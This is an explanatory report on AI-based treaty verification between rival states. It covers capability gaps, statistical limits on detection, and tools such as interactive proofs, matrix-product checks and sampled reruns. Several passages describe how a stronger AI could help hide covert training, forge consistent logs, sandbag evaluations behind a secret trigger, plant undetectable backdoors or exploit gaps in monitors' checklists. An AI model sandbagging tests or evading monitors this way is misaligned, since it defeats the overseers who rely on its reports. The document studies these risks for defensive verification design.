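# Can a weaker AI verify a stronger one? Capability gaps and the limits of AI-based inspection between rival states

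## How would AI inspect compliance, and what does it mean for one side's AI to be stronger?

Verification is how states that have signed an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. During the Cold War, states relied on satellites and seismometers and, towards the end, on inspectors with a right to enter each other's missile plants. Governments that consider limits on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back its own AI while a rival races ahead may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Such a state will therefore want a way to check on the rival before it signs an agreement. AI could do much of the checking but also much of the cheating, and the two sides' AI may not be equally good.

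Computer scientists call the party that demonstrates something the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies these terms to treaties. Plainer names are the inspected party and the inspector. The inspected party is the state whose compliance is in question, together with the AI that works for it. The inspector is whoever does the checking, human or machine. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both.

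Suppose two states agree to cap the amount of computation either may use to train an AI model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed such an agreement, led by the United States and China and centred on verification because the parties do not trust each other. State A has the better AI and decides to cheat. It needs to run several thousand specialised chips for some months, so it asks its best model to plan where to put the chips, how to buy them, which power supply would mask the load, what the paperwork should look like and how few employees need to know. State B, which has satellites, some inspection rights and a model most of a year behind A's, asks that model whether A is cheating.

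The questions B can usefully answer with its model depend on where the violation occurs. A declared site is a facility that A has reported and opened to some form of checking. A covert project is prohibited work that A conducts at an unreported site or hides inside a reported one.

### Three jobs for an AI inspector

To find an undeclared site, B's AI can compare years of satellite images with customs filings, company registers and electricity data, looking for a building that draws too much power or a trading firm that bought too many chips. Human analysts can do this for only a limited number of places at a time, but an AI could do it for every industrial estate in a country. A's AI can use the same data to hide the site. It can pick a location where a heavy electrical load looks normal, split the purchases among firms with a plausible history, and run the kind of search B would run, changing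 the plan until nothing stands out. It may also scatter the chips across many sites. Harack and colleagues adopt the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to look for small buildings as well as giant ones. They rate unilateral methods such as satellite imagery as helpful for learning the broad shape of a rival's activity, but of limited use for learning what its computers are computing.

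At a declared site, the inspector can see the chips but can't be sure what they are computing. According to Baker and colleagues, the inspector has to confirm both that each declared model came from the computation the operator reports and that the reported work accounts for all the use of the chips. B's AI could read the code, compare the logs with power readings, and repeat samples of the computation to see whether the results match. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds that inspectors could use AI agents to search a company's data for signs of violations. But A's AI can fabricate perfectly consistent logs or disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem, and the better programmer would probably win that contest.

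Some rules concern the model itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers, before they deploy a new model widely, to test how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. To check compliance, B's AI would question the model, go through its training records and perhaps examine its internal workings. A's AI might prepare for this by training the model to fail at dangerous tasks unless it is given a secret phrase, or by submitting a less dangerous model than the one in use. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open challenges of model evaluation. This kind of inspection probably depends most on the relative skill of the two AIs, because the evidence is mostly behaviour that A's AI has helped to shape, rather than physical evidence such as a warehouse or power cable.

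Two numbers describe how well an inspector does this work. Detection probability is the chance that the inspector finds a violation within a stated time. The time matters because B gains little by learning of a training run a year after A finished it. The false alarm rate is the chance that the inspector flags lawful conduct as a violation. Both rise when the inspector flags conduct on weaker evidence.

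Suppose, for illustration, that A has 10,000 industrial sites of a suitable size, and that one of them houses the covert project. B's AI flags a covert site 90% of the time and a lawful site 1% of the time, so its list will contain about a hundred innocent sites and, probably, the guilty one. If A must admit inspectors to any hundred sites that B names, B will probably find the project. If the treaty allows only five visits a year, B's chance of finding it that year is under 5%. If A is innocent, it can't easily prove it, because however many sites inspectors find empty, there could still be a hidden data centre at another. Harack and colleagues treat this asymmetry between proving a breach and proving its absence as a basic difficulty of verifying negative claims.

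### Kinds of capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the inspected party's AI and the inspector's. For inspection, parity means a gap too small to change whether the inspector finds what the inspected party tries to hide. The phrase "stronger AI" covers several things, and one side's AI can be ahead in some of them but not others.

Most rankings estimate general ability by averaging results from many kinds of test, but skill at a particular task can differ a great deal from the average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of competition mathematics problems the two were almost level, at 96% for DeepSeek's model and 99% for GPT-5.5. On a set of hard hacking puzzles DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%,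 and on rewriting software tools in a different programming language it scored 44% against 78%. Checking a data centre's logs and code surely has more in common with the hacking and software tasks than with the mathematics, so the average may overstate how well the weaker AI would inspect.

More computing power can partly make up for a model's lack of skill, because it allows more attempts. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. If attempts are independent, ten tries at Kimi K3's rate give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try by a stronger model. This is only an illustration,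 because one success in ten is too little data to estimate the rate well. Extra tries help only when the inspector can recognise a success. A successful break-in is obvious, but a weak model would struggle to tell one correct suspicion of a forged log from nine wrong ones. Repetition might not have helped at all in another part of the assessment, where Kimi K3 failed in all 41 cases to build an exploit that could run any code on the target, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

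Inspection also depends on access to evidence, which is not a property of the AI. A modest model with a trustworthy meter on the power line may inspect better than a much more capable one that sees only what the operator chooses to send. Even if the two models are identical, A starts with a large advantage in access because it knows where the chips are.

### How far apart American and Chinese models are

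CAISI's evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It expresses ability as an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about fourteen, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The scores compare how well the models solve the same test problems and don't measure the chance that one would outwit the other.

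The gap had narrowed a little by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The release dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capabilities index, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The best estimate for 2026 is six to eight months.

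Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, while warning that benchmarks face growing doubts about their reliability. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked roughly equal to American models about two months old. The eight-month figure comes from a suite that CAISI fixed in advance and that includes private tests, which developers cannot train for. These are good reasons to prefer the eight-month figure, but CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, so Beijing might reasonably want a second evaluation.

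An agreement would also change the capability gap itself. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China's developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, for example by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). They argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist during it. If a treaty came with tighter protection of American models, China's inspectors might be further behind than measurements from 2026 suggest.

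All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, and A would presumably use one of those to plan its covert project. B can't measure that model. If B estimates its chance of detection by rehearsing against A's public models, it will overestimate that chance by an unknown amount, and A has every reason not to correct the error. B may keep its own best model secret as well. But China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers. An American agency could likewise download a model that China would be likely to use for inspection and privately test a concealment plan against it as often as it liked. Chinese agencies have no such access to the closed American models.

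### Whose orders the AI follows

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that it may not do what its owners want. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal, the person or body it works for, wants. This kind of alignment does not help an inspector, because if the principal is a state that wants to hide a data centre, the AI will help hide it, as readily as another state's AI will help look for it. Alignment may even make inspection harder, since a covert project staffed largely by obedient AIs needs fewer people who might talk.

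Developers could perhaps build AI that refuses to help with such deceptions, but a government that wants a cooperative version can probably get one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing cyber attacks, and CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals. CAISI measured American models' abilities using versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, so a government agency can already obtain models that are less restricted than the public versions. Those models kept their trained-in refusals, however, so this does not show that a state can get anything it asks for.

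The same issue complicates the proposal for AI agents that read a company's files. AI Frontiers allows for either the company's own agents or external ones that the inspectors trust. The company's agents may be the most capable available, but they may also answer to the company. An agent that B built answers to B but may be too weak to notice what matters. When AI is intent-aligned and states are unequal, the inspector often has to choose between capability and loyalty.

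Two separate questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether hiding or detection benefits more as AI improves on both sides together. The second is how much B's probability of detection falls, and how many more false alarms it must accept, if A stays a fixed number of months ahead. The answers could point in opposite directions. For example, better AI might raise the detection rate between equally capable states from 60% to 90%, but leave a state that is eight months behind with only 40%.

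### What states and experts had in place by late 2026

China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold AI talks in November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Later that month, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans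 should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel depends on what each side chooses to report, and inspectors cannot check a promise of human control that has no stated mechanism.

Expert work was further along. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity. The labels fit tools that other writers have set out in more detail:

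- Oversight relies on people and institutions. Baker and colleagues' version includes whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which states could start soon, though how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how well they lie.
- Proof relies on mathematics. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Chinese contribution, points to tamper-evident records and to cryptography that can show an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.
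- Infrastructure relies on hardware, such as security features inside chips, or devices beside them that record network traffic and power use.

A capability gap should weaken some of these approaches more than others. Interviews and audits depend on which side has better judgement, and a more capable AI can coach the witnesses. Checking a mathematical proof or reading a sealed meter takes less judgement, provided that the inspector can trust the device and the premises of the proof.

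It is less clear how soon a treaty could rely on any of these methods. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get round the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. Many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested. States have narrowed a treaty before when verification fell short. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that the nuclear test ban talks produced a treaty that left out underground tests, which needed intrusive verification. amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, would likewise start with a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while each side withholds its weights and training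 data.

Institutions are also a bottleneck. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in the subject, none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risk. It expects a layered arrangement of technical exchanges and political oversight in the next year or two, rather than a single arms control treaty.

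## What limits detection no matter how capable the inspector is?

An inspector can miss a violation because it misreads the evidence, or because the evidence looks the same whether or not anyone cheated. A more capable AI will misread the evidence less often, but it can't find a difference that the evidence doesn't contain. A standard result in statistics quantifies how much the evidence differs between the two cases.

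### The ceiling on a single record

Suppose B's inspector receives one record from a site in A, such as a day's power log, and must classify it as compliant or a violation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the inspector flags and the share of compliant records that it passes. An inspector that flags everything, flags nothing or decides by coin toss scores 50%.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the probabilities of possible records differ between compliance and violation. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible records, between the probability that a violation produces a record in the set and the probability that compliance does. TV is 0 if both produce every record with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

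Imagine that the log shows only whether power use was low, medium or high:

| Power use | Probability under compliance | Probability under violation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

The set containing only "high" gives a difference of 20 percentage points (40% minus 20%), and no other set gives more, so TV is 0.2. An inspector that flags high readings catches 40% of violations and passes 80% of lawful records, so its balanced accuracy is 60%.

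No inspector can do better with this log, and the proof is short. However sophisticated the inspector's reasoning, it ends in a decision for each possible record, so the whole method amounts to a list of records to flag. The detection probability is the chance that a violation produces a record on the list, and the false alarm rate is the chance that compliance does. Balanced accuracy is therefore:

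½ × (detection probability + 1 − false alarm rate) = ½ + ½ × (detection probability − false alarm rate)

The last bracket is the difference between the two sources' probabilities for one set of records, and TV is by definition the largest such difference. So balanced accuracy is at most ½ + TV/2. An inspector that decides partly at random is mixing several lists of records to flag, and its balanced accuracy can't exceed that of the best list. The inspector reaches the maximum by flagging exactly those records that a violation produces more often than compliance does.

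With a TV of 0, the ceiling is 50%, so even a superhuman AI does no better than a coin flip. The ceiling rises to 60% at a TV of 0.2 and 100% at a TV of 1. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same limit for software that tries to recognise AI-written text. Better algorithms and more training data bring a real detector closer to the limit without changing it. More evidence can raise the limit, and never lowers it if the longer record includes everything in the shorter one.

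Treaty inspectors usually can't tolerate the false alarms that come with the best balanced accuracy. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), on monitors for AI agents, gives a version of the bound that suits them better, in which the detection probability can't exceed the false alarm rate plus TV. The earlier illustration with 10,000 industrial sites assumed an AI that flags a covert site 90% of the time and a lawful one 1% of the time, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. If TV were 0.2, an AI with the same false alarm rate would catch the covert site at most 21% of the time. With the three-level power log, flagging one high reading in twenty keeps false alarms down to 1% but catches only 2% of violations.

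### What more observation buys

Inspectors rarely have to judge from one record. If the total variation distance between the distributions of records under compliance and under violation is a small number e, telling them apart can take on the order of 1/e² independent records, or about 100 when e is 0.1 and about 10,000 when e is 0.01.

To see why, suppose an inspector must tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, so e is 0.1. In 100 tosses the fair coin gives about 50 heads and the other about 60, while luck typically moves either count by about 5. An inspector that uses 55 heads as the cutoff will be wrong about one time in six. After 400 tosses the expected counts are 40 apart and luck moves them by about 10, so the error rate falls to roughly one in forty. The gap between the counts grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the noise grows only with its square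 root. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the inspector needs 10,000 tosses to reach an error rate of one in six.

B would need 27 years to collect 10,000 daily power logs. It could collect 10,000 readings a second apart in under three hours, but neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so together they provide far less information than 10,000 independent ones.

Some violations can be detected with far fewer than 1/e² samples, even at the same TV, because the number required depends on the Hellinger distance, according to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Suppose a violation leaves a record 1% of the time that lawful conduct never leaves. TV is again only 0.01, yet 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest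 that a treaty's automatic filter for forbidden queries to a model could miss many of them and still work, since a useful violation probably takes many queries and catching even one would be serious. The inspector would still have to confirm that the flagged query was a real violation, which may be hard to do without exposing sensitive information.

A patient cheat can respond by putting less into each record. Engineers who study covert radio and optical signals have worked out how much a sender can hide this way. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of information a sender can hide over n uses of a channel grows only with the square root of n. *Covert Optical Communication* (2014) proves a converse: over a long enough period, a sender who attempts more is either almost certain to be caught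 or unable to get the message through reliably.

If the same law holds for computation hidden in the ordinary fluctuations of a data centre, A must wait four times as long to hide twice as much. A project that needs a fixed share of the data centre's capacity would eventually become detectable, but one with modest needs and no deadline might stay hidden. In the model that Ahmadi and colleagues use, the amount A can hide also depends on the noise left after the watcher subtracts everything it can predict. A better AI might predict lawful activity more closely and so leave A less noise to hide in, but some noise would remain.

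### Missing information and missing ability

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, splits the distance between an inspector's balanced accuracy and a perfect score into three parts:

- What the evidence lacks. This part is ½ − TV/2, and no inspector can reduce it without different evidence.
- What the inspector does not know. Some records give a violation away only to someone with the right background facts. If the inspector lacks those facts, the best rule it could draw up separates the two sources by less than TV, and this part is half the difference.
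- What the inspector fails to use. This part is whatever remains between the best rule it could have drawn up and the score it gets.

For example, if TV is 0.8, perfect use of the evidence would give a score of 90%. B does not know A's maintenance schedules, and the best rule that works without them separates the sources by only 0.5, so B can score at most 75%. If B's AI then scores 60%, it falls 40 points short of a perfect score: 10 because the evidence is limited, 15 because B does not know the schedules, and 15 because the AI makes poor use of what it has. Intelligence on A's maintenance could recover some of the points lost to missing knowledge, and a better model or better instructions could recover some of those lost to poor use.

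Xu measured these parts in a setting where he could set TV exactly. Nine language models monitored privacy for an AI service with many customers. In each of 40 scenarios, a customer asks for a personal detail, the assistant states a value, and the monitor must block the reply if the value came from another customer's records. TV is 0 when the leaked values are just as plausible as the correct ones. Xu raised TV by replacing a growing share of the leaked values with ones of the wrong kind, such as the blood type "O+" for a delivery address. At a TV of 1, every leaked value is of the wrong kind, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the field scores 100%.

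When TV was 0, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best possible. When TV was 1, they averaged 60.9%, and the best model reached 70%. Xu then told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models he tested with and without this instruction, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. That closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score, so most of the gap came from not being told what to look for. When TV was 0, the same instruction left scores at chance, as the bound requires.

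Xu detected no link between a model's capability and the size of its shortfall, but this is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, because a sample of nine models can reveal only a strong link. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the frontier of late 2026. Xu also limited each bare verdict to 40 tokens, a few dozen words at most, which left little room to reason. A newer model with more room to reason might well produce the check unprompted.

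*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) found that a stronger monitor was better at using logs of an AI agent's work to tell cheating on a score from honest failure. On identical logs, a small Llama model ranked a cheating episode as more suspicious than an honest failure with the same kind of inflated score 64% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. There were only 14 cheating episodes, so Gemini's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. A program with just two rules scored 98% and caught all 14.

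The program's success depended on having rules written for the tricks in advance. When Kezendirane tried a trick that wasn't named in the rules or the monitors' instructions, the program caught none of 25 cases. Gemini also caught none, although it usually described correctly what the agent had done. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. Under a treaty, A's AI would look for exactly the methods missing from B's checklist, and a stronger AI would presumably find more of them. Inspectors can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a panel of AI models was given the reference answers but marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses of computer code as incorrect.

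Better reasoning does not make up for missing evidence. Xu returned to the case where TV is 0 and gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed. The second run raised their average from 50.5% to 65.8%, and adding a rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90%. Monitors that had the rule but had to imagine the second run stayed at 50.4%. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. A right to rerun some of A's computations could therefore help B more than a better model would.

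A rerun helps only if the inspector compares the right things. In one experiment, monitors that compared just the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of lawful replies, because harmless wording also varies between runs. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the monitors, whereas a state that knew which details the inspector compares would cheat elsewhere.

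Some differences may also be present in the evidence but too hard for any practical inspector to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can build behaviour into some models that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model. AI systems have begun to test assumptions of this kind. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a research version of Claude found a new quantum attack on widely used encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

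### What keeps a stronger AI from leaving no trace

If A's AI can reduce the total variation distance between cheating and compliance to zero across everything B sees, B cannot tell the two apart, however good its AI is and however many records it reads. If any difference remains, a weaker inspector has something to find, but finding it may take more observation or skill than the inspector has.

A TV of zero is most plausible for evidence that A's AI produces itself. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model which can draw every distinction a weaker model draws can in principle copy the weaker model's answers exactly. No test based on answers, however hard the questions, could then tell a dangerous model from the weaker, harmless one it copies. The proof shows that such a copy exists, but not that the stronger model can work out how to produce it. If it misjudges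 how the harmless model behaves, its answers will differ somewhere. A milder version of this problem already affects the detection of AI-written text. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, TV falls as models get better at matching human writing, and every possible detector gets worse with it.

A can also lower TV by making its lawful conduct look suspicious. If A's permitted jobs regularly produce the same odd power readings as a covert project would, B learns nothing from them. Treaty drafters can raise TV by narrowing what counts as lawful. *DiFR* (2025) does this for operators who run a trained model for users. The method fixes the random seed, the number that determines the model's chance choices, so the output of a correct run can vary very little. An inspector with a trusted copy of the model can then detect, within 300 tokens of output, that the operator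 has substituted a heavily compressed version.

Evidence that A does not control is a more general obstacle to hiding a violation. Mahran shows that if the inspector checks sources of evidence against each other, a party that controls one source can use it to hide only what all the others miss. Even flawless computer logs written by A's AI would have to agree with a meter that B owns. Physics also limits disguise, because training a model takes extra computation and therefore extra energy, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out. But Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat will take the route where detection is least likely, so the whole regime detects violations only about as well as its weakest part. That part may be the search for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, with active concealment, inspectors could not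 rule out hidden facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Disguising a violation may also take more resources than the violation is worth. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter at a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models for users. Training usually makes power use rise and fall about once a second, and the paper's detector looks for that rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. With the same readings, a more capable AI could have improved that detection rate by at most four percentage points.

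They then tried eight disguises. The only one that worked well was to vary the amount of work sharply from one training step to the next. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows. Over a day, however, small differences added up, and the detector caught 87% of these runs with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not have flagged them however long the monitoring lasted.

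In small trials, varying the work also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by between 93% and 267%. The increase could be quite different for frontier models, because the trials used a language model with only 30 million parameters and simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues also note that they tested a limited range of disguises. A much more capable AI could search through many more and might find one that requires less extra computation.

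## When can a weak checker verify the work of a much stronger AI?

An inspector that only watches is limited to the evidence that reaches it. If B can also question A and insist on answers, it can sometimes settle a matter that its own AI could never have worked out, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 equals 89 times 97, but finding those factors takes a search. For a 600-digit number of this kind, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody has publicly completed the search.

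Not all tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write. *my ai model delta compared to christiano* argues more broadly that checking is easier than solving only for problems that are easy to check, and that most practical questions, even which fridge would best suit a buyer, are not easy to check. B can often check easily whether a given computation produced a given result, but it has no easy way to check whether a research programme is harmless.

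### Proof by questioning

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has only a modest computer and a private source of random numbers. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

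Suppose A says that two metal samples differ in a way that B's instruments can't detect. B tosses a coin out of A's sight to choose a sample, hands it to A and asks which one it is. If A is telling the truth, it answers correctly every time. If the samples are identical, A can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is under one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince B that the samples differ, even though its own instruments still can't detect the difference.

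In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a weak checker can verify a stronger prover's answers by questioning it, for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games under perfect play, so a poor player could check a much better player's claim that White can always win.

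The proof turns claims into sums. Suppose A claims that a polynomial in 100 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1, comes to a total T. That is about 10³⁰ terms, far too many for B to add. Instead:

1. A sends B a polynomial in the first variable alone, which it says is the result of summing over the other 99.
2. B checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to T. If T is false, A can pass this check only by sending a false polynomial.
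3. B picks a random number for the first variable, and A must now justify the value of its polynomial there, which is a claim about 99 variables.
4. They repeat this until no variables remain, and B evaluates the original polynomial at a single point.

Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. Unless B picks one of those points, a false claim about 100 variables leads to a false claim about 99, and so on down to a value that B can compute. If B chooses each time from about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers, the chance that a false claim goes undetected through all 100 rounds is roughly one in 10¹⁶.

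That calculation doesn't depend on A's ability, so it holds for a capability gap of any size. It does depend on A being unable to predict B's random numbers. An AI that had broken into B's random-number generator could convince B of any claim, true or false. Shamir's general method may also require more work than an honest prover could do. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a version that keeps the prover's work feasible for a large class of ordinary computations.

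### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in AI training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the result of a matrix multiplication. Suppose A reports that X times Y equals Z, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Recomputing the product by the standard method takes about 2 × 10¹² additions and multiplications.

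B instead draws a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies Y by r, multiplies X by the result, and compares the answer with Z times r. Each of these three multiplications involves a matrix and a single list, and takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations. One check therefore takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations and 20 checks take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, less than a hundredth of what recomputing would take.

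If Z is correct, the two sides always match. If an entry of Z is wrong, the test multiplies its error by one of the random digits. Whatever the rest of that row contributes, at most one of the digit's two possible values can make the row's total error zero, so each check catches the false product at least half the time. Twenty checks all miss it less than once in a million. *Maverick* (2026) describes a version that draws r from a larger set of numbers. The chance of a miss is then at most one divided by the size of the set, so a single check may be enough.

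A must report Z before it learns r. Otherwise, it can add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from another in the same row, choosing two entries that r multiplies by the same digit, so that the errors cancel. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the claimed product before the checker draws its random numbers. *Maverick* also notes that the test saves no computation when the job is itself to multiply a matrix by a single list. Generating text for one user at a time consists largely of such jobs, so the test suits training and large batches of requests better.

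Real chips round their results, so even an honestly computed Z is slightly wrong. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) compared results from Nvidia and AMD chips with a more precise calculation and found that entries in products of size 16,384 were off by up to about 0.005. The checker must allow for errors of that order. When Veit corrupted single entries, the test missed every error of up to half the tolerance and caught every error of at least one and a half times the tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the zeros and ones with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The chance of a miss still falls exponentially with repetition, at a rate that depends on the size of the error and the precision of the hardware.

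So A could compute its declared products less precisely than it reports, stay within the tolerance and keep the chip time it saves. It might also try to steer a model with errors too small for the test to detect. Veit's trials corrupted one entry at a time, so they don't show how much a state could gain by spreading small errors over whole matrices.

The test adds little computing time on large matrices. Veit found that on an Nvidia H100, ten checks on matrices of size 32,768 added 0.48% to the multiplication time at standard precision and 2.69% in the coarser number format common in training. At size 1,024, the checks took almost twice as long as the multiplication.

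Moving the evidence may be harder than checking it. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so it can multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices every 4 milliseconds. Each result takes up 200 megabytes at two bytes per number. To check everything, B would need to receive 50 gigabytes a second from every chip, plus the inputs.

### Rerunning a random sample

Sampling avoids most of that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. To stop A from editing the register afterwards, B can require a cryptographic hash of it before picking which jobs to rerun. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

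If 1% of the logged jobs are false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. B therefore has a 95% chance of catching at least one, the same as with a telltale record that a violation leaves 1% of the time. That chance is almost the same whether the log contains 100,000 jobs or 100 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks B needs for a 95% chance is three divided by the share of jobs that are false, so B needs about 3,000 checks if one job in a thousand is false.

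B should sample by chip time rather than by job, because otherwise A could put all its forbidden work into one very large entry among thousands of small ones. Suppose A has a million declared chips and diverts 5,000 of them to a covert project. Then 0.5% of the declared chip time is false, and B needs about 600 checks. If each check repeats an hour of one chip's work, a trusted centre with 100 similar chips could finish in six hours, provided the records include whatever each checked chip received from its neighbours.

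A's cleverness can't affect which jobs B picks at random to rerun, but it can affect whether a rerun exposes a false one. A rerun shows that the code produces the logged result, not that its purpose is lawful, so A could still hide a forbidden computation inside an innocent-looking job. Speed is a less obvious weakness, and how much A can exploit it depends directly on the capability gap. Baker and colleagues list as an open challenge how to estimate the best efficiency that a given job could reach on a given cluster. If B's AI thinks that a job needs 100 hours and A's better engineers can do it in 80, A can log 100 and use a fifth of its chip time for something else. Every rerun would match, and the power meters would show busy chips throughout.

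Honest jobs can also fail to match when rerun. Chips add numbers in varying orders, and because they round, the order can change the result. One slightly different number can lead a language model to choose a different word, and the rest of its answer then diverges. Veit cites an experiment that ran one model in twelve hardware and software setups. Outputs diverged on 96.6% of test questions in the coarser number format, compared with 2.2% at standard precision. Forcing one common training operation to give identical results every time reduced its speed by up to 37.9%.

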